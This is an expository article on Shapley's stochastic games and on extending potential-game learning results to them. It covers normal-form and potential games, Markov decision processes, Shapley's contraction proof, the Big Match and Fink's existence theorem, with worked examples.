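# Shapley's stochastic games and the extension of potential-game methods to them

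## Potential games, repeated play and Markov decision processes

A stochastic game models several decision-makers who act repeatedly in a situation that their actions change. The American mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953. At each stage, the game is in one of a number of states, and each player picks an action. The state and the players' actions together determine each player's payoff at that stage and the probabilities of the next state. Examples include fishing fleets that draw on one stock and firms whose investments this year affect next year's market. Computer scientists, who often call the model a "Markov game", use it for multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several programs learn by trial and error in a shared environment.

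A potential game is simpler than a stochastic game. The players act once, there is no state, and a single function, the potential, tracks what any player gains by changing its own action. Dov Monderer and Shapley worked out the theory in 1996, and researchers have since applied it to traffic, competition between firms and wireless networks. Potential games are appealing for learning because players who improve their own payoffs also increase the potential, so several simple learning rules lead them to a Nash equilibrium, where no player gains by changing its action alone. *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games* (Leonardos, Overman and colleagues, 2021) examines whether this carries over to games with states. Any answer builds on the theory of games without states and on the theory of Markov decision processes, which have states but only one player.

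### Games in normal form

A normal-form game consists of players 1 to n and, for each player i, a finite set of actions and a payoff function uᵢ. The payoff function assigns a number to every joint action, which is a combination of one action per player. All players choose simultaneously. A joint action is written (aᵢ, a₋ᵢ), where aᵢ is player i's action and a₋ᵢ is the other players' actions.

A player may also randomise. A mixed strategy xᵢ gives a probability to each of player i's actions, and a pure strategy puts probability 1 on a single action. When players draw their actions independently, each combination of mixed strategies yields an expected payoff for every player, and this expected payoff is linear in each player's own probabilities. A combination x is a Nash equilibrium if

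uᵢ(xᵢ, x₋ᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(yᵢ, x₋ᵢ) for every player i and every alternative strategy yᵢ.

In an ε-equilibrium some player may still be able to gain by deviating, but by no more than ε.

Nash (1951) proved in *Non-Cooperative Games* that every finite game has at least one equilibrium. Starting from any combination of strategies, he computes each action's gain over its player's current strategy, counting zero if it would do no better. Each player then shifts probability towards the actions with positive gains. This rule maps the set of strategy combinations continuously into itself, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem it leaves at least one combination unchanged. At such a fixed point, no action does better than its player's current strategy, so the combination is an equilibrium. The proof gives no method for reaching one, since players who applied the rule repeatedly might circle the fixed point forever.

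Some games have an equilibrium only in mixed strategies. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. Player 1 wins a coin from player 2 if the sides match and loses one if they differ. The loser would always have won by showing the other side, so no pair of fixed choices is an equilibrium. In the only equilibrium, both players choose at random with equal odds.

### Two meanings of repeated play

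In the theory of learning, players play the same game repeatedly and adjust as they go. In each round, a player draws an action from a mixed strategy, observes some result and revises the strategy for the next round. The player reacts to what the others have been doing and does not try to influence what they will do later. Fudenberg and Levine (2009), in *Learning and Equilibrium*, repeat the usual defence of this short-sightedness, that if every round pairs strangers from a large population, nobody gains by giving up payoff today to influence an opponent they will probably not meet again. This defence is weak when the same few players meet every time, and short-sightedness is then simply an assumption about how the learners work.

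In the theory of repeated games, by contrast, a strategy can depend on the whole history of play. The best-known result is the folk theorem, which Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) state in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*. If the players care enough about the future, any feasible payoffs that give each player more than the minimum to which the others can hold that player are the payoffs of some Nash equilibrium of the infinitely repeated game. Threats sustain these equilibria, since everyone keeps to a given pattern until one player departs from it, and the others then hold that player to that minimum for good.

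Potential-game methods belong to the theory of learning. They concern whether players who adjust their strategies separately will settle at an equilibrium of the game itself, one that does not depend on threats.

### One function for every player's gains

Monderer and Shapley call a game an exact potential game if some function Φ on the joint actions satisfies

uᵢ(aᵢ′, a₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) = Φ(aᵢ′, a₋ᵢ) − Φ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)

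for every player i, every pair of actions aᵢ and aᵢ′, and every choice a₋ᵢ by the others. The equation covers changes by one player at a time. When two players change together, Φ may go up while both of them lose.

Weighted and ordinal potential games loosen this definition. In a weighted potential game, each player's gain equals the change in Φ times a positive constant wᵢ specific to that player. In an ordinal potential game, the gain and the change in Φ need only have the same sign. Arefizadeh, Nedić and Dasarathy (2024), in *On Characterizations of Potential and Ordinal Potential Games*, also use a generalized ordinal version, in which every profitable change of strategy raises Φ, but a change that raises Φ need not be profitable.

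The exact definition has an equivalent form that is often easier to work with. Subtract Φ from player i's payoff. By the defining equation the difference stays the same when player i alone changes its action, so it can depend only on what the others do:

uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) = Φ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) + dᵢ(a₋ᵢ).

The function dᵢ is the dummy term. It may greatly affect player i's welfare, but player i cannot influence it, so it does not affect player i's choice. An exact potential game is therefore a common-interest game, in which every player receives Φ, plus a term for each player that only the others control.

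The battle of the sexes shows the split. Two people want to spend an evening together, but player 1 prefers a concert and player 2 a football match. An evening apart is worth nothing to either.

| Player 1, player 2 | Payoff of player 1 | Payoff of player 2 | Potential Φ | Dummy term of player 1 | Dummy term of player 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| concert, concert | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | −1 |
| concert, match | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
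| match, concert | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| match, match | 1 | 2 | 2 | −1 | 0 |

In each row, a player's payoff is the potential plus that player's dummy term. Player 1's dummy term is 0 when player 2 goes to the concert and −1 when player 2 goes to the match, whatever player 1 does. The potential does not measure welfare. It is 1 when each player goes alone to their own preferred event and 0 when each goes alone to the other's, though both players' payoffs are 0 in either case.

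We can find these numbers by setting Φ = 0 at (match, concert) and going through the four joint actions, changing one player's action at a time. Player 1 switches to the concert and gains 2, so Φ is 2 at (concert, concert). Player 2 switches to the match and loses 1, so Φ is 1 at (concert, match). Player 1 switches to the match and gains 1, so Φ is 2 at (match, match). Player 2 switches back to the concert and loses 2, which returns Φ to 0 at (match, concert). Arefizadeh and colleagues give the general construction, in which the difference in potential between any two joint actions is the sum of the gains of the players who switch along a path that changes one player's action at a time. A game's potential is therefore unique up to an added constant.

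In a four-cycle, player i switches between two actions, then player j does, then i switches back, then j switches back, while everyone else's actions stay fixed. A game has an exact potential Φ if and only if the four gains, each counted for the player who moves, sum to zero on every four-cycle. In the walk above, the gains +2, −1, +1 and −2 sum to zero, so the walk returns to its starting value. If Φ exists, each gain equals a change in Φ, so the gains cancel around any closed path. Conversely, Monderer and Shapley showed that zero sums on all four-cycles imply zero sums on every closed path. The sum of gains between two joint actions is then the same along every path, so these sums define Φ consistently.

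Suppose that in matching pennies the current loser switches sides at each step. Each switch raises that player's payoff by 2, from −1 to 1, and after four switches the players are back where they began, with gains totaling 8. The game has no exact potential, because the gains around the cycle would then have to sum to zero. It has no ordinal potential either, because a function cannot rise at each of four steps and return to its starting value.

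When payoffs vary smoothly in continuous actions, the test becomes a condition on derivatives, because the payoff changes around a very small four-cycle depend on cross-derivatives. Arefizadeh and colleagues prove that a game with twice continuously differentiable payoffs on a convex set has a potential exactly when ∂²uᵢ/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ = ∂²uⱼ/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ for every pair of players. For example, if firms each choose a quantity xᵢ and sell at a price A − B(x₁ + … + xₙ), the cross-derivative of each firm's profit with respect to its own quantity and any rival's is −B. The game therefore has a potential, whatever the firms' separate production costs.

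An exact potential requires the gains round each cycle to sum to zero, and rescaling one player's payoffs can break this condition. Multiplying player 2's payoffs in the battle of the sexes by ten, as a change of currency would, makes the gains round the cycle +2, −10, +1 and −20. The game then has no exact potential, but it still has a weighted one, with weights 1 and 10. Other games have only an ordinal potential. Suppose that player 1 gains 1 or 2 from switching to a new action, depending on what player 2 does, while player 2 always gains exactly 1 from switching to its own new action. No choice of weights makes the gains round the cycle sum to zero, but the number of players who have switched is an ordinal potential. If no payoff differences are zero, an ordinal potential remains valid after small changes in the payoffs, but an exact potential in general does not.

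### Congestion games

The leading examples of potential games are older than the general theory. In 1973 the American game theorist Robert Rosenthal studied games in which each player chooses a set of resources, such as the roads on a route, and the cost of using a resource depends only on how many players use it. Let c(k) be the cost to each user of a resource with k users. Rosenthal's potential adds up c(1) + c(2) + … + c(k) for every resource, as though its users had arrived one at a time, each incurring the cost at the time of arrival. A player who switches from a road with k users to another with m saves c(k) on the old road and incurs the new road's cost at m + 1 users. The two roads' sums change by exactly these amounts, so a player who lowers their own cost by switching lowers the potential equally.

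Four drivers choose between two roads. The narrow road takes 10 minutes times the number of drivers on it, and the wide road always takes 25 minutes. With 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 drivers on the narrow road, the potential is 100, 85, 80, 85 and 100. Its minimum is at two drivers, which is an equilibrium because switching roads would take a narrow-road driver from 20 minutes to 25 and a wide-road driver from 25 to 30. Minimising the potential need not minimise total driving time, which is 90 minutes at this equilibrium but would be 85 with only one driver on the narrow road. That arrangement is not an equilibrium, because any one of the other three drivers could save five minutes by switching to the narrow road.

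Monderer and Shapley showed that every finite exact potential game has the same structure as some congestion game, so Dong, Wang and Yu (2024) treat the two classes as interchangeable in *Convergence to Nash Equilibrium and No-regret Guarantee in (Markov) Potential Games*.

### Why separate learners reach an equilibrium

Suppose players change their actions one at a time, and only when the change raises their own payoff. Each change raises Φ, so no joint action can repeat, and the process must stop because there are finitely many joint actions. It stops at a pure Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing their action. Every finite potential game therefore has a pure equilibrium, for instance wherever Φ is largest. A generalized ordinal potential is enough for this argument. If players in an exact potential game move only for gains of at least ε, they stop after at most (max Φ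 − min Φ)/ε changes. Without this threshold, the process may pass through a huge number of joint actions, a problem studied in the theory of computational hardness.

Games without a potential have no such guarantee. *Cycle structure of best-response dynamics in random bimatrix games* (2026) studies games with random payoffs in which two players take turns, each choosing the best reply to the other's current action. Play often cycles forever through a few actions even when a pure equilibrium exists.

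Learners seldom take turns, however, so a different argument is needed for players who all adjust at once by small steps. Φ extends to mixed strategies by taking expectations. The slope of player i's expected payoff with respect to the probability of one of its actions is the expected payoff of that action against the others' current strategies. By the dummy-term formula, this equals the corresponding slope of Φ plus dᵢ. Dong and colleagues, who work with costs instead of payoffs, write the two gradients as equal. They differ by dᵢ, but dᵢ is the same for all of player i's actions, and adding a constant to every action's score does not shift probability between actions. So when each player takes a step up the gradient of its own payoff and then projects back to the nearest point at which its probabilities are non-negative and sum to 1, the players together carry out exactly one step of projected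 gradient ascent on Φ, and none of them needs to know Φ.

Small gradient steps increase Φ because its gradient cannot change abruptly. Since Φ is a polynomial on a bounded set, there is a number L such that the gradient changes by at most L times the distance moved. With step size 1/L, each round raises Φ by at least (L/2)‖x⁺ − x‖², where x and x⁺ are the strategies before and after. The total increase cannot exceed max Φ − min Φ, so the movements must shrink, and after T rounds the smallest of them is at most of order 1/√T. A point where the projected step moves no player is an equilibrium, because each player's payoff is linear in their own probabilities, so if any deviation were profitable, a small step toward it would be too. A point where the projected step is small is an approximate equilibrium. Reaching an ε-equilibrium therefore takes on the order of 1/ε² rounds.

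The battle of the sexes shows what "small" means. Let p and q be the probabilities with which players 1 and 2 go to the concert. The expected potential is Φ = 3pq − p − 2q + 2. Player 1's advantage from the concert over the match is 3q − 1, the slope of Φ in p, and player 2's is 3p − 2, the slope of Φ in q. At p = q = ½, Φ is 1.25, player 1's advantage is +½ and player 2's is −½. If each player moves their probability by a tenth of their advantage, p becomes 0.55, q becomes 0.45, and Φ rises to about 1.29. If each moves by the full advantage, player 1 goes to the concert for certain and player 2 to the match, and Φ drops to 1 because each player responded to the other's old probability.

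From the same start, p = q = ½, the small steps lead to p = ⅔ and q = ⅓. This is a mixed equilibrium where Φ is 4/3 and each player expects only ⅔, less than either would get from any evening together. It is also a saddle of the potential. A start with p + q slightly above 1 ends with both at the concert, and a start slightly below 1 ends with both at the match. Convergence to a Nash equilibrium guarantees that neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, but not that the equilibrium is a good one.

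A best reply is the largest step a player can take. Suppose player 1 goes to the concert and player 2 to the match, and from then on each plays the best reply to the other's last choice. They swap places every evening, so the potential alternates between 1 and 0 and neither player ever earns anything.

When two players in a large potential game best-respond simultaneously, they normally end up in a cycle of length two. Ashkenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and Plumb (2025), in *Simultaneous Best-Response Dynamics in Random Potential Games*, draw the potential's value at each joint action independently at random and prove that, with enough actions, play reaches such a cycle within log ε / log(¾) rounds with probability at least 1 − ε. For a probability of 95 per cent, that is about ten rounds. Their model gives both players the same payoff up to a constant, but the result covers every exact potential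 game with such a potential, because adding a term to a player's payoff that depends only on the other player's action does not change the player's best replies.

The reason is that the play splits into two separate sequences. One consists of player 1's action in round 0, player 2's reply in round 1, player 1's reply to that in round 2 and so on. The other starts with player 2's action in round 0. The players take turns improving in each sequence, so Φ rises until the sequence reaches a pure equilibrium. If both sequences reach the same equilibrium, play settles there. If they reach different ones, (a, b′) and (a′, b), the players alternate between (a, b) and (a′, b′), each of which takes one player's action from each equilibrium. In the battle of the sexes, the sequences end at different equilibria, which are the two evenings the couple could spend together. A large random game has many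 pure equilibria, so the two sequences are unlikely to reach the same one. The split works only for two players. With three or more, Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues found in simulations that simultaneous best replies reach an equilibrium with a probability that approaches 1 as the number of actions grows.

The problem can persist even when players reply to the other player's whole record instead of the last round alone. Fudenberg and Levine retell an example of fictitious play, the rule by which each player chooses a best reply to the observed frequencies of the other's past actions. Two players choose A or B, and each earns 1 if their choices differ and 0 if they agree. This is a potential game, since the payoffs are identical. Both players start with weights of 1 on A and √2 on B, so each believes the other is slightly more likely to choose B and plays A. The weights become 2 and √2, both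 play B, and their choices continue to agree in every round. The frequencies tend to one half each, as in a mixed equilibrium, but the players earn nothing. Hofbauer and Sandholm proved that the process converges in potential games under mild conditions if players choose better actions with higher probability but never with certainty. According to Fudenberg and Levine, the proof uses the potential to build a function that moves in one direction as beliefs evolve.

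### What the proofs rely on

All of these arguments need Φ to have an upper limit, and they need moves that come one at a time, in small steps, or with some noise. The gradient argument also needs payoffs that are linear in each player's own strategy, since otherwise a stationary point need not be an equilibrium. Most importantly, the arguments assume that the game is the same in every round, so an increase in Φ in round 5 carries over to round 6. If the couple's evenings alternated between the game above and one with all payoffs reversed in sign, in which they want to avoid each other, each round would still have a potential that every profitable change raises. But the players would undo on one evening what they gained on the previous one, so no single total would keep rising.

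Playing the same game every day also makes actions easier to compare. A player's action today affects only today's payoff, so the player can judge it by that payoff alone. If today's actions also help to decide which game the players face tomorrow, the value of an action depends on the future, including the player's own future behaviour. This difficulty arises even when there is only one player.

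### One decision-maker in a changing state

A Markov decision process has one decision-maker, a finite set of states and a finite set of actions. In state s, action a gives an immediate payoff r(s, a), and the next state is s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). These probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A stationary policy π gives the probability π(a | s) of each action in each state, regardless of what happened before.

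The value of a policy from state s is the expected discounted sum of payoffs:

V(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …], starting from s,

where rₜ is the payoff at stage t and the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Leonardos and colleagues read γ as a chance of continuing: after each stage the process stops with probability 1 − γ. The chance that stage t takes place at all is then γᵗ, and the expected plain total of payoffs up to the stop equals the discounted sum.

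An infinite sum over possible futures looks hard to optimise, and the Bellman equation, named after the American mathematician Richard Bellman, makes it manageable. It splits the value into the payoff now and the value of wherever the process goes next. The best achievable value V* satisfies

V*(s) = maxₐ [ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V*(s′) ],

with the sum running over the next states s′. The equation has exactly one solution. Start from any guess for V*, put it into the right-hand side, and the result is a new guess whose largest error is at most γ times the old one. Repeating this shrinks the error to zero. A policy that picks a maximising action in each state is optimal from every starting state, so a single decision-maker never needs to randomise or to remember.

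A fishery starts each year either full or empty. In a full year, a moderate catch earns 2 and leaves the stock full, while a heavy catch earns 3 and leaves it empty the next year. An empty year earns nothing, and the stock is full again the year after. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, always fishing moderately is worth 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20 from a full stock and 0.9 × 20 = 18 from an empty one. These values satisfy Bellman's equation, because a heavy catch from a full stock would be worth only 3 + 0.9 × 18 = 19.2. When γ is below ½, the heavy catch is better. A fisher who considered only the present year's payoff would choose the heavy catch for any γ.

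Solving the Bellman equation requires r and P. A policy gradient method can do without them. It treats the probabilities π(a | s) as adjustable numbers and moves them in the direction in which the value rises fastest:

π ← projection of (π + η∇V),

with step size η and the same return to valid probabilities as in the one-shot game. The gradient has a clear structure. Its entry for action a in state s is N(s) × Q(s, a), where N(s) is the expected discounted number of visits to s and Q(s, a) is the value of taking a once in s and following π afterwards. A state that the current policy hardly ever visits contributes hardly anything, however much is at stake there.

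Suppose the fisher makes the heavy catch with probability x whenever the stock is full. The value from a full stock is then V = (2 + x)/((1 − γ)(1 + γx)), which is about 17.2 at γ = 0.9 and x = ½. The full state receives about 6.9 discounted visits, and one heavy catch is worth 0.55 less than one moderate catch, so the slope in x is about −3.8. Gradient steps bring x down to 0, the optimal policy. In a game played once, expected payoff is linear in a player's own probabilities, and this linearity makes flat spots equilibria. Here, even with only one decision-maker, the value is not linear. The policy affects how often the fisher faces the same choice again, so x also appears in the denominator, and for γ = 0.9 the value is convex in x. Markov decision processes have a weaker property that serves the same purpose, gradient dominance, by which a policy's shortfall from the optimum is limited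 by the remaining slope.

A learner who does not know the process can estimate the gradient from experience. In the version that Leonardos and colleagues use, the learner follows π until the process stops at random, adds up its payoffs, and multiplies the total by the sum of the gradients of log π(a | s) over the actions it took. Actions taken in runs with high totals become more likely. The estimate is correct on average but noisy, especially for rare actions, because the derivative of log π is 1/π. Learners therefore keep a minimum probability on every action.

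All of this carries over to one player in a stochastic game as long as the other players keep their stationary policies fixed. Averaging over the others' actions gives an expected payoff and next-state probabilities for each of the player's own actions in each state, and these define a Markov decision process. Leonardos and colleagues define a Nash policy as one in which each player's policy is optimal in the process that the others' policies create. When another player revises its policy, the payoffs and transition probabilities of that process change, so a policy that was optimal may no longer be.

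## Shapley's stochastic games

Shapley (1953), in *Stochastic Games*, proved that two players who keep changing each other's decision processes can still reach an equilibrium when one player's gain is the other's loss. Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, call his model the first general dynamic model of a game. Shapley's proof reduces an endless game to a set of one-shot games. This reduction fails when there are more than two players or when their interests are not directly opposed. Equilibria still exist in those games, but they are much harder to handle.

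### The model of 1953

Two players move among a finite number of positions, later called states, each with its own payoff table. In state s, player 1 chooses a row i and player 2 simultaneously chooses a column j. Player 2 then pays player 1 r(s, i, j), which may be negative, and the game either moves to state s′ with probability p(s′ | s, i, j) or stops. The players know all the tables and probabilities, and they always know the current state. Takahashi (1962), in *Stochastic Games with Infinitely Many Strategies*, describes the transition probabilities as "jointly controlled" by the players. Each player has to weigh the current payoff against the chance of reaching a state with a better table.

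The probability of stopping is whatever the moves leave over, 1 − Σ p(s′ | s, i, j). Shapley required it to be positive in every state and for every pair of choices. Since there are finitely many of these, there is a smallest stopping probability, δ. The chance that the game lasts beyond t stages is then at most (1 − δ)ᵗ, so it ends sooner or later with probability 1. If no single payoff exceeds M in size, the expected total is at most

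M + (1 − δ)M + (1 − δ)²M + … = M/δ,

as Kalogiannis (2021), in *Shapley's Stochastic Games*, works out. Without this requirement, a player who earned 1 at every stage would have an infinite total, and comparing strategies by their totals would make no sense.

A player's choice at each stage may depend on everything that has happened so far. The number of such strategies is enormous, and most of them make distinctions that seem pointless, such as acting differently in the same state because of a payment made fifty stages ago. A stationary policy depends only on the current state, and Shapley showed that players lose nothing by restricting themselves to such policies, even against an opponent who uses the full history.

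### Stopping, discounting and two special cases

We can turn a discounted game into a stopping game by multiplying every transition probability by γ and stopping the game with the remaining probability 1 − γ. The discount factor is then the probability that the game continues after each step, as it can be with one player.

The converse takes one more step, because Shapley let the chance of stopping depend on the state and the actions. The construction divides every transition probability by γ = 1 − δ and adds a state with zero payoffs that the players never leave. The probabilities of moving on from any state summed to at most 1 − δ, so after the division they sum to at most 1, and any shortfall becomes the probability of moving to the new state. Discounting by γ at each stage cancels the division, so every possible course of the game contributes as much to the expected total as before.

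The equivalence holds only for expected totals, because the actual total in a stopping game also depends on when the game happens to end. Raghavan notes in *Finite-Step Algorithms for Single-Controller and Perfect Information Stochastic Games* that later authors worked with the discounted form.

If there is only one state and the stopping probability is always the same, the players repeat a single matrix game with discounted payoffs. If player 2 has only one column in every table, only player 1's choices affect the payoffs and transitions, so the model is a Markov decision process. Neyman's *From Markov Chains to Stochastic Games* defines such processes as stochastic games with a single player.

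### The proof

The proof builds on the theory of one-shot matrix games. Let B be a table of payments from player 2 to player 1, where player 1 picks the row and player 2 picks the column. A mixed strategy for player 1 guarantees some minimum expected payment whatever the column, and a mixed strategy for player 2 limits the expected payment whatever the row. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that the highest guarantee equals the lowest limit. This number is the value of the table, val B, which is 0 in matching pennies.

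Suppose the players knew what the game would be worth to player 1 from each state at the next stage, and call these numbers w(s′). The choice in state s would then be a one-shot game with the entries

r(s, i, j) + Σ p(s′ | s, i, j) w(s′),

with the sum running over the next states s′. Call this table B(s, w). Its value is what the game is worth today, given what it will be worth tomorrow. The Shapley operator T carries out this step for all states at once: (Tw)(s) = val B(s, w). When player 2 has only one column, the value of the table is its largest entry and T is the right-hand side of Bellman's equation.

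The numbers w are not known in advance, but the correct ones, v, must satisfy Tv = v. Shapley showed that this equation has exactly one solution because T is a contraction, meaning that applying it to two different guesses for w brings them closer together.

If each entry of a table changes by at most d, the table's value changes by at most d, because player 1's old optimal strategy still guarantees at least the old value minus d and player 2's still limits the payment to the old value plus d. Now take two guesses, w and u, that differ by at most d in every state. The corresponding entries of B(s, w) and B(s, u) differ by at most d times the probability that the game continues, which is at most 1 − δ. So Tw and Tu differ by at most (1 − δ)d, which makes T a contraction. When T is applied repeatedly to any guess, each change is at most (1 − δ) times the previous one, so the guesses converge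 to a solution v of Tv = v. The solution is unique because the distance between any two solutions would be at most (1 − δ) times itself, and so must be zero.

It remains to show that v(s) is what the original game is worth from state s. Let player 1 always use, in each state s, a mixed strategy that is optimal in the table B(s, v). Whatever player 2 does at that stage, the expected payoff now plus the expected value of v at the next state is at least v(s), with 0 counted if the game stops. The same inequality holds at the next state and at every state after that. Chaining t of them together gives

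expected payoffs over t stages + expected v at stage t + 1 ≥ v(s).

The second term is at most (1 − δ)ᵗ times the largest absolute value of v, so it vanishes as t grows, and player 1's expected total is at least v(s). The same reasoning with the signs reversed shows that player 2 can hold that total to at most v(s) with a stationary policy. Both guarantees hold however the opponent's behaviour depends on the history. The game therefore has a unique value from every state, and both players have optimal stationary policies.

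In *Discounted Stochastic Games*, Sorin proves a version that allows for approximate play. If a player's strategy in every table is within ε of optimal, the player's total loss relative to optimal play is at most ε/δ, because a loss of up to ε can recur at every stage until the game ends.

Starting from w = 0, n applications of T give the value of the game cut off after n stages. The stages after the cut are worth at most (1 − δ)ⁿM/δ, so the values of the cut-off and full games differ by at most this amount. The optimal strategy in the cut-off game depends on both the state and the number of stages left.

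### A game with an irrational value

A game with one state shows the method at work.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | player 1 gets 1; play continues with probability ½ | player 1 gets 0; play ends |
| Row 2 | player 1 gets 0; play ends | player 1 gets 1; play ends |

If the game is worth v, the table to solve has 1 + v/2 in the top left corner, 1 in the bottom right corner and 0 elsewhere. When a table has positive numbers a and b on the diagonal and zeros off it, player 1 does best to make the two columns equally good. This means playing row 1 with probability b/(a + b), which guarantees ab/(a + b). The value must therefore satisfy

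v = (1 + v/2)/(2 + v/2), or v² + 3v − 2 = 0.

The solutions are (−3 ± √17)/2. No payoff is negative, so the value is the positive solution, about 0.5616. Applying Shapley's operator repeatedly, starting from 0, gives 0.5, 0.5556 and 0.5610. Because δ = ½, the proof guarantees only that each step at least halves the error, but in this game each step reduces it about tenfold.

Player 1's optimal policy is to play row 1 with probability 1/(2 + v/2), about 0.44. Row 1 is the only row that can lead to further play, but player 1 uses it less than half the time because player 2 has a reason to avoid column 1. If player 1 considered only immediate payoffs, they would play each row with probability ½. Player 2 could then hold player 1 to an average of 0.5 by always choosing column 2, which ends the game at once.

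All the payoffs and probabilities in this game are rational numbers, but its value contains √17. A one-shot matrix game with rational payoffs always has a rational value. Attia and Oliu-Barton (2019), in *A formula for the value of a stochastic game*, recall that this value is the determinant of some square submatrix divided by the sum of that submatrix's cofactors, which takes only arithmetic to compute. In a stochastic game the unknown value also appears inside the matrix, and solving for it can require a root. Therefore, no finite sequence of additions, subtractions, multiplications and divisions can solve every stochastic game exactly. Raghavan lists classes of games for which arithmetic is enough, including those in which one player alone controls the transitions and those in which only one player has a choice in each state. When one player controls the transitions in a zero-sum game,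 a single linear program finds the value.

For other games, Shapley's iteration can be slow. With δ = 0.01, the proven error bound takes nearly 700 rounds to shrink by a factor of a thousand. Pollatschek and Avi-Itzhak proposed a faster method, which solves the tables for both players' strategies, calculates the payoffs if the players kept those strategies forever, and uses these payoffs as the next guess. In the game above, the first two guesses after 0 are 0.5714 and 0.561555, and the true value is 0.561553. Raghavan reports that in Breton's experiments on random games with 15 states and 15 actions per state, this method was the fastest whenever it converged. However, Pollatschek and Avi-Itzhak proved convergence only for games in which the players' actions have a limited effect on the transitions. Hoffman and Karp's method always converges. It keeps only player 2's strategy from the tables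 and finds player 1's best reply to it by solving a Markov decision process.

### Play without discounting

Shapley's proof requires δ to be positive. If the game never stops and nobody discounts the future, players may care about their average payoff per stage. Multiplying discounted totals by 1 − γ makes them comparable to this average, since a payoff of 1 at every stage then has the value 1. Bewley and Kohlberg proved in 1976 that these rescaled values approach a limit as γ approaches 1. Proving that the players could guarantee this limit without discounting was harder.

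The difficulty already arises in a game called the Big Match. Each day, player 1 chooses Top or Bottom and player 2 chooses Left or Right. If player 1 chooses Bottom, player 1 earns 0 against Left and 1 against Right, and the game continues. If player 1 chooses Top, player 1 earns 1 against Left and 0 against Right, and receives that same payoff on every later day. *A tutorial on Zero-sum Stochastic Games* (Renault, 2019) gives the value as ½ for every discount factor.

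Player 1's optimal stationary policy in the discounted game is to play Top with probability (1 − γ)/(2 − γ), which is about 0.09 for γ = 0.9 and 0.01 for γ = 0.99. As γ approaches 1, this probability falls to 0, and a player who never chooses Top earns nothing against an opponent who always chooses Left. Without discounting, a fixed positive probability of Top also guarantees nothing, because if player 2 always chooses Right, player 1 will eventually play Top and earn nothing from then on. No stationary policy therefore guarantees a long-run average above 0, although the discounted values converge to ½ as γ approaches 1.

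Blackwell and Ferguson found in 1968 that player 1 can get as close to ½ as desired by using the record of play. Mertens and Neyman (1982), in *Stochastic games have a value*, extended the idea to all zero-sum stochastic games with finitely many states and actions. In their strategy, player 1 keeps a running score of how far past payoffs have exceeded the target and divides the game into blocks of stages. In each block, player 1 follows the optimal stationary policy of a discounted game, whose discount factor is closer to 1 when the score is higher. In the Big Match, player 1 therefore takes fewer risks with Top when past payoffs have been higher. For any ε > 0, such strategies guarantee each player a payoff within ε of the limit value, both in the long run and in every sufficiently long finite game. They require players to see past payoffs, which Attia and Oliu-Barton point out is unnecessary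 in the discounted game.

### Why a best reply can be stationary

With discounting, stationary policies are enough for a player facing stationary opponents, whether or not the interests conflict and however many players there are.

When all players except player i use stationary policies, they do not react to the past, and player i faces a Markov decision process. Let w be the solution of its Bellman equation. Since w(s) is the maximum over all actions, every policy of player i, including one that uses the whole history, satisfies

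expected payoff now + γ × expected w at the next state ≤ w(s)

at every stage. Multiply the inequality for stage t by γᵗ and add up all the stages. Each expected w at a later state appears once on each side and cancels, which leaves an expected discounted total of at most w at the starting state. If player i always picks an action that attains the maximum in the current state, every inequality becomes an equality and the total reaches w. So player i has a best reply that is stationary and does not even randomise.

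The argument fails if another player's strategy depends on past play. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. If the game is repeated and the opponent cooperates until the first defection and defects from then on, the payoff to cooperating today depends on earlier play, even though the game has only one state. A best reply may then have to depend on the past as well.

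The result makes it easy to check whether stationary policies form an equilibrium. In a game with ten states and three actions per player in each, a player has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 stationary policies that do not randomise, plus infinitely many other policies. Checking whether any of them beats the current policy takes only 30 comparisons, one for each action in each state. Each comparison tests whether the player would do better by using that action once and then returning to the current policy. If none of the 30 deviations does better, the current policy satisfies Bellman's equation and is optimal.

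### Fink's theorem for many players

Fink (1964), in *Equilibrium in a Stochastic n-Person Game*, extended the theory to any finite number of players, whose payoffs need not sum to zero. His example is a market where n competing firms each make a new decision every period. He proved that every such discounted game with finitely many states and actions has a Nash equilibrium in stationary policies. Takahashi independently reached the same result.

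This does not follow directly from Nash's theorem. Each player has finitely many deterministic stationary policies, so the theorem applies to the one-shot game in which the players choose among them. In an equilibrium of that game, a player may draw one policy at random at the start and keep it throughout. An opponent could then learn from early play which policy the player had drawn, and might profit by responding to it. A player with a randomised stationary policy draws a new action at every visit to a state, so an opponent learns nothing about later draws from early play.

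Farina (2024), in *Markov (aka stochastic) games*, proves the theorem by applying Nash's own method in every state. For given stationary policies π, let Vᵢ(s) be player i's value from state s, and let Qᵢ(s, a) be the value of taking action a once and following π afterwards. The gain from action a is gᵢ(s, a) = max(0, Qᵢ(s, a) − Vᵢ(s)). Each player then changes its probabilities by the rule

πᵢ(a | s) ← (πᵢ(a | s) + gᵢ(s, a)) / (1 + Σ gᵢ(s, b)),

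with the sum running over all of player i's actions b in state s. The values solve a system of linear equations that has exactly one solution for γ < 1, so they vary continuously with π, and so does the right-hand side of the rule. By Brouwer's theorem, some profile of policies stays the same under the rule.

In this profile, all the gains are zero. Since Vᵢ(s) is the average of Qᵢ(s, a) over the actions that player i uses in state s, at least one of these actions does no better than the average and has a gain of zero. The rule divides that action's probability by 1 + Σ gᵢ(s, b), so the probability stays the same only if the sum is zero. No action in any state therefore improves on the current policy. This means that each player's values satisfy the Bellman equation of the process it faces, and each policy is a best reply among all policies, including those with memory. The profile is an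 equilibrium from every starting state. Finding an equilibrium is hard in general, and this proof, like Nash's, gives no method for doing so.

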